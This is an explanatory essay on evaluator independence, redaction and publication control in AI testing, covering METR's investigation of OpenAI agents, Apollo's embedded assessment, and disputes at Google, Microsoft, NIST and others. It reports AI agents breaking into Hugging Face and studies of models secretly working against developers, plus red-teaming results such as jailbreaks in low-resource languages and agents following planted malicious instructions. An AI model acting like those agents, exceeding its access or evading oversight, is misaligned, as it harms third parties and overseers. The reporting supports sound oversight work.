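By August 2026, METR was disclosing the terms of its access in detail. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the terms.

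The investigation covered seven questions and a period that OpenAI had defined, from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The researchers were originally to spend two days on the premises. After they raised questions in their first report to OpenAI about how the company had put the data together, OpenAI invited them back for two more days. They noted in their second report that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts on a third visit, bringing the total to six days.

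METR took no payment, in line with its standing policy, but it accepted credits for OpenAI's models. The researchers estimate they used about $400,000 worth.

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. This right was very broad, since nearly everything they learned on the premises was non-public. The redactions the researchers marked were narrower. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 excerpts from the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, so the researchers paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures related to transcript length and part of one agent's name. The stated reason in each case was intellectual property.

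The researchers and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to mark each redaction. In case they could not, the report's first page has a redaction summary statement, according to which OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions" apart from the redactions noted in the text. If OpenAI had cut something important and rejected every description of the gap, the researchers would have had to change that statement, and readers would have known that something was missing, but not what it was.

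The statement covers only redactions. OpenAI also gave feedback on the draft, and the researchers made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Readers can't compare the draft with the published version, so they can't tell whether it became milder, or by how much.

METR relies on good working relationships with companies, and the three researchers knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They admit in a footnote that this also affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They do not report any threat by OpenAI.

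Critics can reasonably ask what "independent" means here. The company being investigated chose the dates, supplied the data and the credits, could cut the text, and would decide whether to invite the same people again. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human's, and concludes that the result was "not exactly a complete study". (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

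Wijk and colleagues do not claim that the study was complete, but they stand by their substantive claims despite the pressure they describe. They say OpenAI was forthcoming, sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts and more data whenever they found gaps, and they call the exercise an excellent precedent. Their fear of deterring other companies was not just self-interested, because if no company invites investigators in, the public will learn about the next incident only from the company responsible.

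That is a fair defense of accepting the terms, but it doesn't remove the effect on the report. A reader can't tell whether an author softened a sentence to protect METR's access or the practice of outside investigation, and the sentence is equally soft either way. If this concern skewed the report's tone or emphasis, it probably did so in OpenAI's favor, so the report's criticisms deserve more confidence than its reassurances.

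### The case for confidentiality

Developers have serious reasons for wanting these powers. A company's lead over its rivals can depend largely on methods that a competitor could copy from a few pages of notes. Evaluators are an unusual risk because the same few organisations test several companies' models. People who spoke to Reuters said that Anthropic and OpenAI both worry that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals. This could happen without any dishonesty, because someone who has seen how one company solved a problem can't forget it when advising another.

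Leaks can also make AI more dangerous. A training method that makes models more capable could reach a developer with weaker safeguards, and an exact description of a company's monitoring could help an attacker evade it. Even someone who doesn't care about the companies' profits might accept these reasons for secrecy.

Confidentiality also helps evaluators get access. No law or agreed standard governs these reviews, so a company that can't protect its secrets can stop inviting anyone. OpenAI would probably not have handed over a thousand unredacted transcripts if the researchers had been free to post them online. Although some of the evidence stayed private, the public got conclusions from people who had seen it. Company review before publication can also improve those conclusions, since the company's engineers may recognise a mistake that an outsider with six days could not.

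Evaluators also need secrets of their own, such as hold-out sets that guard against contamination. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptographic and hardware-based ways to meet both sides' needs. For example, protected hardware could run a secret test on a secret model and release only the score. This suits a fixed set of questions better than an investigation in which people read transcripts, change their minds about what matters and ask the developer's staff for explanations.

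Confidentiality becomes a problem when the same fact is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. A person familiar with past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. Suppose the non-profit finds that in 30% of the tasks in one stage of Model K's training, an answer that hid a failure earned a higher reward than an honest one. That would be strong evidence that the training encourages deception. To judge how serious it is, readers need to know what the tasks were and how the company calculated the rewards, which a rival would also like to know.

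Here the two sides could compromise by having the non-profit publish the 30% and its conclusion while the company redacts the recipe. A compromise is harder when the secret is the model's architecture, its basic internal design. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers rely on this text to notice bad intentions. A new architecture could do more of the reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read. An evaluator asked whether bad intentions would be detectable may need to know about such a change, and may be unable to explain the answer without revealing it.

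In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic announced that METR staff would have "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic excluded model architectures from what employees should share, because it considered the risk of a leak too high. The rule is clear and protects a real secret, but it also covers one of the facts most likely to determine whether anyone can still read what a model is thinking.

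### Editorial control in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters anonymously that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One such person said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

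Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators who have worked with it before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while they establish a working relationship. OpenAI said it does not seek approval over the full text. It normally redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

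These replies narrow the accusation more than they refute it. Anthropic confirmed that it wants the right to approve reports from new evaluators, who have the least reputation to fall back on if they object. A trial period is understandable while a firm is still learning how the models work, but a right to comment would be enough to deal with honest mistakes. A right of approval also lets the company block a report that has no mistakes. OpenAI's position is better in principle, although a right to redact anything non-public, as in the METR investigation, can come close to a right of approval. The evaluator's freedom to report that the company made redactions limits that power.

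The negotiators also discussed having company employees observe embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators from working at more than one developer at a time. The second measure would reduce the chance of leaks, but it would also make evaluators more dependent, because an evaluator that works with only one developer has more to lose by annoying it.

More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. At the end of September, the US president and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that includes independent evaluation but doesn't settle who controls the report.

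### Three dismissals

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to explain what the documents mean. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, shortly before it announced its next agreements with evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation.

The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI's security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with the researcher. OpenAI fired them a week later. It says that an internal investigation found they had violated "clear policies for handling sensitive information", and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns.

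The three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak says the company told him he had broken its trust by dealing with a third party "through unsanctioned channels". They had been pressing OpenAI internally about new architectures that could make models more capable but harder to understand. They feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to close a channel to outside oversight.

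The public evidence can't settle the matter. Disappearing messages are consistent with hiding a leak, but many people use them out of habit, and they also destroy the record that might have cleared the three. Both accounts could be partly true. Employees can break a real rule while trying to help an evaluator, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people who have caused it trouble. To test whether OpenAI did so, an outsider would have to know how it treated similar breaches by other staff.

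Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they make an evaluator's work harder. Employees now know that three colleagues lost their jobs over contact with an outsider, so they may not tell a visiting researcher about a problem even when the rules allow it.

### Four agreements in November

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised access to resources such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and staff, depending on the assessment. Thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes further terms.

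| Evaluator | What it examines | Time | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | It may speak only with staff OpenAI has authorised |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
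| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | It can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Not stated | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

(Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.)

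A company can also matter to an evaluator as a possible buyer. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Even a rejected offer may affect how readers see an evaluator's reports, since the company could make another one.

Apollo Research's terms are the most fully described, and their redaction rules are better than those METR had in August. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how each redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to describe the conditions and limits of its work, and calls it essential.

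The rule about conversations is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule is reasonable because an engineer can be mistaken and an evaluator shouldn't publish gossip as fact, but it works well only if Apollo can get access to the logs. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, although it agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavorable.

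OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, and Apollo can suggest others. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that if an employee outside this group approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This prevents the employee from raising a concern quietly.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships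 with evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

The critics are right that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise, since an employee can ask a colleague a question without a list of approved names. But the agreements would still have been a considerable step if Altman had promised nothing. thezvi also says they fall short, but is glad they exist because nobody forced OpenAI to sign them. The more serious gap may be that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. thezvi considers checking this an embedded evaluator's primary function. Better access to Slack would not fix that gap if the question remained out of scope.

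### Apollo's complaint

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo used its right to discuss the limits on its access. Alex Meinke, its head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI treated the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. Chen said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He also expressed disappointment at what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open.

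The two descriptions may refer to the same thing. The disputed part of training is reinforcement learning, and Chen confirmed that the run in question used more computing power than any other of its kind at OpenAI. That run can still be only one part of one model's training. Elbadil (2026) reports a stronger claim by an OpenAI employee that the access covers a frontier model's entire training. This would contradict Meinke, but Elbadil gives no evidence that would show which account is right.

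Whether this access is enough depends on what Apollo has to establish. It is supposed to assess four claims:

- training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not bring out such behavior;
- models have not attempted it during OpenAI's internal use;
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Complete records of one large training run could give Apollo a good deal of evidence about the first claim for that run. They don't cover what other models did when OpenAI's staff used them for daily work, so the third claim needs different data. Nightingale argued in a memo that the access was insufficient and that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

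OpenAI might reply that the assessment has two stages and that Chen was describing only the initial access. If so, Apollo complained early, but with some reason. Four months is a short time, and an evaluator that waits until the end to object has no time to use whatever it gains. Publicity is also the main way an evaluator in Apollo's position can put pressure on a developer. It is understandable that Chen, as a negotiator, objected to it, but OpenAI had agreed that Apollo could speak publicly about its limits, and that right would be of little use if Apollo could exercise it only after everything had been decided.

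Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused. Infobae notes that this leaves the actual limit unclear. If Apollo asked for the records of internal use and OpenAI refused, Meinke's complaint is strong. If Apollo hasn't asked, Chen's invitation to request more access is a reasonable answer, and Apollo can test it by requesting those records.

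## What happens when an employer or a government objects to its own researchers' findings?

Apollo could complain about OpenAI in public because its agreement allowed it to. People who test models for their own employer rarely have that right. The company owns what they write at work, and they usually need its approval before submitting a paper to a conference. If it refuses, there is little public record of the findings. Scientists at a government institute are in much the same position.

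The public usually hears of such a case from a researcher who quit, lost a job or spoke to a reporter anonymously. That researcher may have a grievance, and personnel rules or trade secrets may keep the employer from answering fully. Cases in which the author agrees that a paper was bad and drops it go unreported, so the known cases can't show how often employers block sound work. They can still reveal a good deal about individual decisions, because the two sides often agree on what the employer asked for and disagree only about the reason. Sometimes a reporter also obtains a draft and compares it with the published text.

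An employer may also be right to object. Readers tend to take a paper by a company's staff as the company's own view, and the company's internal reviewers may know of an error or a missing experiment that the authors overlooked.

### Google and "Stochastic Parrots"

In the autumn of 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, and six co-authors submitted a conference paper on large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and now run chatbots. The paper reviewed published research rather than testing one model. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises its warnings that training uses a lot of energy, that nobody can check such large collections of text for racist content, and that fluent output can fool people. Google was already using a model of this kind in its search engine.

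In November, managers told the authors to retract the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. Fortune (2020) reports that both Gebru and the company described a request to withdraw it.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google AI, gave the company's reasons in an email to staff. He wrote that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it left out newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said that the authors had allowed one day for internal review instead of the required two weeks.

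Gebru's colleagues answered in an open letter. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020), they wrote that an expert and Gebru's manager had approved the paper in September, and that nearly 30 colleagues had assessed it before it entered the formal process. Vice's *Google's Firing of an Ethics Researcher Shows the Limits* reports that the paper was formally submitted on 7 October and approved the next day. The letter also said that the authors got no written feedback and no chance to revise, although the final version was not due for more than a month. Gebru later heard the criticisms read aloud from a confidential document.

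The two-week rule is a weak reason for the demand. According to the letter's figures, reported by Vice, 41% of internal approvals came after the deadline, so Google evidently did not enforce the rule on everyone. Google had also approved this paper, five weeks before the objection according to the petition that AIWI describes.

Dean's complaint about missing research is harder to judge. MIT Technology Review found 128 references in the draft, including several to the kind of work he said was missing, though the authors argued that this work had not gone far enough. Nicolas Le Roux, a researcher at Google, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. But the language researcher Yoav Goldberg, who had read an earlier draft, called the final version "much improved in many ways" in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*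 (2021), so the draft probably did need work. Missing references are a reason to ask for a revision, though, and Emily Bender, a co-author at the University of Washington, said she was very open to adding some. Dean's stated reasons don't explain why Google demanded a withdrawal instead.

Gebru replied with conditions for staying, including that Google tell her everyone it had consulted and their exact feedback. Dice's *Google Firing A.I. Ethicist Ignites Diversity Controversy* (2020) quotes Dean's email, in which he wrote that she had offered to leave if the conditions weren't met and that Google accepted her resignation. Gebru says the company fired her. In the Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020), she describes a dismissal email in which Google also objected to a message she had sent colleagues about its record on hiring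 women. The dispute was therefore about more than the paper, and there is much better evidence of what Google wanted done with the paper than of why Gebru left.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues presented *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) on 10 March 2021, according to UW News' *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021). The published version lists four authors, one of them under the name "Shmargaret Shmitchell". In slides for a talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022), Bender credited all seven authors, including Margaret Mitchell, who co-led the ethics team with Gebru, and three people missing from the published list.

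Google's objection changed the list of authors far more than it hid the argument. Readers could no longer tell from the paper that five of its seven authors had worked at Google when they wrote it, though their employment there is a good reason to take its warnings about Google's technology seriously. The argument was still published largely because two of the authors worked for a university. If all seven had been Google employees, the company could probably have prevented its publication.

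### Drafts and published versions

In late December 2020, about three weeks after Gebru left Google, Reuters reported that a wider policy there required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before taking up certain topics, including bias in Google's own services. According to the investigation, reprinted in Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), reviewers asked authors in at least three cases not to cast Google's technology in a negative light. Reuters also described how the text of several papers changed.

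| Subject of the paper | Before the review | As published |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content | Concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation, with a mention of YouTube | The systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, with no Google product named |
| Machine translation | A reference to mistakes by Google Translate | The authors used Google Translate, and a separate sentence mentions fixing inaccurate translations |
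| Language models that repeat private data | Such leaks could break copyright or European privacy law | No legal risks |

Reuters saw a draft of the paper on recommendations itself, and relied on unnamed sources for the other two. Google declined to comment.

The cut to the paper on private data is easy to defend. Its authors were computer scientists, and a company has good reason not to let them speculate in print about which laws its products break. The published paper still included the important finding that a model can reproduce personal data and even a page of a Harry Potter novel. The change to the recommendation paper was worse. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide from the real challenges. A list of dangers then became a list of benefits. Both lists may be accurate, but someone who reads only the second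 will be misled about what the authors thought.

A change made before publication is harder to detect than a silent edit made afterward. When OpenAI changed numbers in its Astra announcement, an internet archive had already saved the old ones. People outside Google learned about the earlier wording of the recommendation paper only because a source showed Reuters the draft.

### A critique of Google's chip design

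Google refused to let some of its own researchers publish a critique of an AI system that the company had developed for chip design. In June 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the system could arrange the parts of a computer chip in under six hours, and that its layouts were as good as those of human engineers, or better. Satrajit Chatterjee and other Google researchers then compared the system with older methods, including simulated annealing, in which a program makes random changes to a layout and becomes steadily less likely to accept changes that make it worse. They concluded that the AI system did not beat these methods. Google fired Chatterjee in March 2022.

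Google told the *New York Times* that it had thoroughly vetted the *Nature* paper and that the critique did not meet its standards. Goldie accused Chatterjee of waging a misinformation campaign against her and Mirhoseini. Chatterjee sued Google for wrongful dismissal.

In 2023 outside researchers published their own tests of the AI system, and older methods and a commercial program generally did better. One of the researchers, Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, had written an admiring commentary to accompany the *Nature* paper. That September *Nature* attached a note warning readers that the paper's performance claims were in question, and Kahng retracted his commentary.

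A year later the journal removed the note and published an addendum by the team behind the paper. They explained that the system works best after training on other chips, and they released a version already trained this way. They also objected that Kahng's team had skipped this training and used far less computing power.

*Nature*'s editors looked into the concerns and neither corrected nor retracted the paper, which is evidence in Google's favor. Critics still dispute the results, and an addendum doesn't settle which method is better. But the public argument gave outsiders a clearer account of the practice stage and a trained system to try, both of which they needed to check the claim. Google could have started that argument earlier by letting the critique appear in 2022 with a reply from Mirhoseini and Goldie. Instead, the company that had promoted the original result decided whether a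 test of it was good enough to publish. COPE tells journal editors with a conflict of interest to leave such decisions to someone else.

### A removed letter at Microsoft

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, was testing image generators in his own time when he found what he believed was a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model that Microsoft used in its own products. He reported the problem in early December 2023, and Microsoft told him to take it to OpenAI. On 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to take DALL-E 3 offline. Jones says Microsoft's legal department told him to delete the letter immediately and promised to explain why. He says he deleted it but never received the explanation.

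Microsoft said it had recommended its internal reporting channels so that it could check his findings before he went public. Both companies also said they had investigated and found that his technique did not get past their safety filters.

Microsoft's request to check first was reasonable, since a post describing a working way around a safeguard can help people misuse the model. But if the technique didn't work, as the companies said, the letter revealed nothing dangerous. The companies could then have answered it publicly, and readers could have compared the two accounts.

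After the deletion, Jones wrote to members of Congress in January 2024. In March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board about violent and sexual images from Microsoft's Copilot Designer. Within days of the press coverage, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts he had named. This suggests that at least some of his warnings were sound and that publicity got a faster response. It doesn't show that the December letter was right, because the March complaint concerned ordinary prompts rather than a trick for getting past the filters.

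### Publication review at DeepMind and OpenAI

More recent reports describe approval systems more often than single papers. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* published an investigation of Google DeepMind based on interviews with seven current and former scientists. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), which retells the investigation, the company had added stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to protect its lead in AI. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), from Investing.com, mentions a six-month embargo on some papers and a requirement for several approvals.

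Commercial secrecy partly explains why an employer might object to its researchers' findings. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that researchers may not publish papers that reveal secrets about Gemini, Google's main model, and few companies would allow that. But Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, the company also held back work in which Google's models performed worse. Unlike a training method, which rivals could copy, a low score would give them little they could use except in advertising.

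Researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. In one such case, according to the *Financial Times*, the worry was that the paper would look like a hostile act against a competitor. DeepMind told the newspaper that its new policies preserve its teams' ability to publish, and a person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws.

Six months is a long delay for an evaluation. A new training method is still useful to other researchers after that time, but few people may still be using a model by the time its weakness is reported, and everyone who used it in the meantime was not warned.

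The security researcher Nicholas Carlini left DeepMind a month before the *Financial Times* report and explained why under his own name. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder and that he had managed to publish only because he was willing to "force my way through, regardless of what the rules say." He went to Anthropic, a competitor, so he has some interest in how the two companies compare, though he also advised readers never to trust a company completely. His account is good evidence that a prominent researcher found the process obstructive, but because he chose not to describe the individual disputes, outsiders can't use it to judge whether any particular objection was wrong. It also suggests that a steady flow of published papers is weak evidence of a company's openness, because less stubborn colleagues may have given up.

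OpenAI faced a similar accusation in December 2025, when *Wired* reported that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy. Four people close to the matter made the claim, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). OpenAI answered that it had only expanded the scope of its economic research team.

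The economist Tom Cunningham had left that team in September. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message described a tension between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one colleague also left. Cunningham now works at METR, the evaluator that later investigated OpenAI's agents. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had made a milder complaint when he left in 2024. He wrote, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, that so many people reviewed OpenAI's output "from so many different angles" that he found it hard to publish on everything important to him.

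None of these accounts identifies a finished study with a negative result that OpenAI refused to release, so they don't show that the company suppressed a particular finding. According to Gizmodo, though, the chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, who runs the research, reports to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who is known for managing political and public relations crises. Someone whose job is to defend the company's reputation therefore has authority over research that could damage it. Chatterji's team has published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That may well be accurate, but the public would have more reason to trust it if the economists reported to someone else.

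In 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over their contact with an outsider, which gave their colleagues another reason not to argue with a refusal.

### The red-teaming report that NIST never published

Governments test AI models too, and they have political reasons to care about the results. In October 2024, at a computer security conference in Arlington, Virginia, researchers spent two days trying to make AI systems misbehave, an exercise known as red teaming. It was part of a program run by NIST, the US standards institute, and the non-profit Humane Intelligence. The targets included Meta's language model Llama, a generator of video avatars and a security product now owned by Cisco. The companies took part voluntarily and sent representatives.

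The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that the participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Llama, for instance, explained how to join terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Gujarati, Marathi or Telugu. Other systems leaked personal data or helped plan cyberattacks. The participants also tested NIST's own guide to AI risks, AI 600-1, and found some of its categories too vague to use.

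The participants wrote a report, but NIST did not publish it. One participant confirmed this from their own account in a short post, *unofficial publication* (2025), noting that this was in January 2025 and telling readers to "draw your own conclusions." Donald Trump, who took office that month, had said he would revoke the previous administration's orders on AI.

NIST's reason for withholding the report is less certain than the timing suggests. People familiar with the matter told *Wired* that NIST wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. MPost's *NIST's Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) adds that the report was one of several AI documents held back for this reason. An anonymous participant suspected a retreat from anything associated with diversity programs, and others pointed to a new focus on weapons of mass destruction or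 to the government's wish for closer ties with technology companies. A former NIST staff member said that releasing such work had already been "very difficult" under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department, which oversees it, declined to comment.

No public account describes an order from the new administration to withhold the report. Officials may have guessed what their next superiors would dislike and acted in advance. If so, they responded to pressure without being asked to, and an investigator might not find even an email about it. But the institute also had its own reason to hesitate, since the report criticised its risk guide. An agency can reasonably delay a report while it checks such criticism, but after several months it should be able to publish the report with a reply or explain what is wrong with it.

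The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, contains evidence both for and against a political motive. It called for NIST's risk framework to drop references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion, and the unpublished report had used misinformation as one of its tests. But the plan also proposed a government hackathon to look for weaknesses in AI systems, which is close to what the participants in Arlington had done, so the administration evidently did not object to the method.

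Some of the work has since become public. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), presented at the same conference a year later, describes the design of the exercise but does not list the 139 methods. The organisers chose the red team from the 30 best performers in an earlier online round with 457 participants, and let them attack the products of four companies. The paper names NIST as the partner in the online round but attributes the Arlington exercise to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner", although *Wired* had already named the institute.

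Alice Qian Zhang, a doctoral student who took part, told *Wired* that publication would have helped people see how the risk guide works in practice. The delay also disadvantages users of the tested products. Anyone can download Llama, so other researchers can repeat the attempts in Gujarati or Telugu, but only if they think to try those languages.

### The published evaluation of DeepSeek

At the end of September 2025, another part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation that the government was eager to release. The center, which had replaced the US AI Safety Institute that June, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Under the Action Plan, the center was to study Chinese models for signs of Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish the results where appropriate.

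The Center reported that the best American model was well ahead in software engineering and cybersecurity. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The Center also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the report showed that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

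Critics called the evaluation political. The software developer Eric Hartford argued that it presented an openly shared model as a security threat without finding any hidden malicious code in it. He also said it blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running a downloaded copy on one's own computer, which doesn't have to send data anywhere.

Hartford's distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to use DeepSeek, but it doesn't cast doubt on the 94% figure. A model can comply with malicious requests even if it contains no hidden code and sends no data to anyone. Outsiders can also download the model, run similar attacks and see whether they get a similar figure. The choice of tests is easier to criticize. The Center measured how often models repeat the Chinese government's claims, but ran no matching test for misleading claims by the American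 government. Its results can show whether DeepSeek favors Beijing's version of events, but they can't rule out a similar bias toward Washington in American models.

Lutnick's conclusion also went beyond what the Center measured. A large gap in resistance to attack is a good reason not to build a customer service agent on DeepSeek without extra protection, but it doesn't show that all foreign AI is dangerous, because the Center had tested only one foreign company's models.

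The Commerce Department oversaw both reports, and both found that people could get around a model's safeguards. It released the one about DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, with a statement from the Secretary, while the one about mostly American products and NIST's own risk guide stayed unpublished. Two reports are too few to prove a policy, especially when the reason for holding back the second is still disputed, but they are enough to show that a government's interests can speed up publication as well as prevent it. The DeepSeek figures may be entirely correct, but it is unclear whether the department would have announced them as prominently if DeepSeek had come out ahead.

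## What happens when a company disputes an outside evaluation of its product?

Employees usually need the company's permission to publish their findings, and embedded evaluators accept a contract that lets the company redact theirs. People who test a product already on the market have agreed to neither restriction. The company may learn of their results only days before the public does, and by then its main options are to argue, offer better evidence or look for a breach of its terms of use.

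### The tool missing from Stanford's test

In May 2024, researchers at Stanford and Yale published *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a test of whether AI tools for legal research invent or misstate the law. LexisNexis had promised lawyers "hallucination-free" citations, and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, had said its method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". The researchers assembled 202 legal questions, registered them publicly before the test, pasted each one into the products by hand, and graded the answers themselves. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it made a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported what it said.

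The first version of the Stanford study compared LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI with Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Ask Practical Law AI 18%, according to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). Both hallucinated on just over 17%, so the difference in accuracy came mostly from questions that Ask Practical Law AI didn't properly answer, because it searches only a collection of guides, checklists and templates. The study left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which Thomson Reuters sells for general legal research.

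Thomson Reuters objected that *AI on Trial* had tested one of its tools on something the tool wasn't built to do. This was a sound objection to the comparison. LawSites added that the "nearly zero" remark, which the paper quoted twice, was about the company's untested Westlaw tool. Greg Lambert, who manages knowledge services at a law firm, tried one of the paper's questions on the Westlaw tool, asking why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the ruling that legalised same-sex marriage. The tool correctly replied that she hadn't.

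But Thomson Reuters had kept the right product out of the study by refusing the researchers' three requests for access. The company says it granted access in the days before publication, after seeing an advance copy, while Magesh and colleagues say it did so after the first release. Even by the company's account, the researchers had only days to run and grade 202 questions before publication.

The researchers had acknowledged that Ask Practical Law AI was a more limited product, but they could have foreseen how people would use the comparison. LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* advertised an accuracy rate more than three times its rival's. LexisNexis was also disputing the study, telling LawSites that its own analysis found far fewer hallucinations, that the researchers defined "hallucination" broadly, and that it had upgraded the product since the test.

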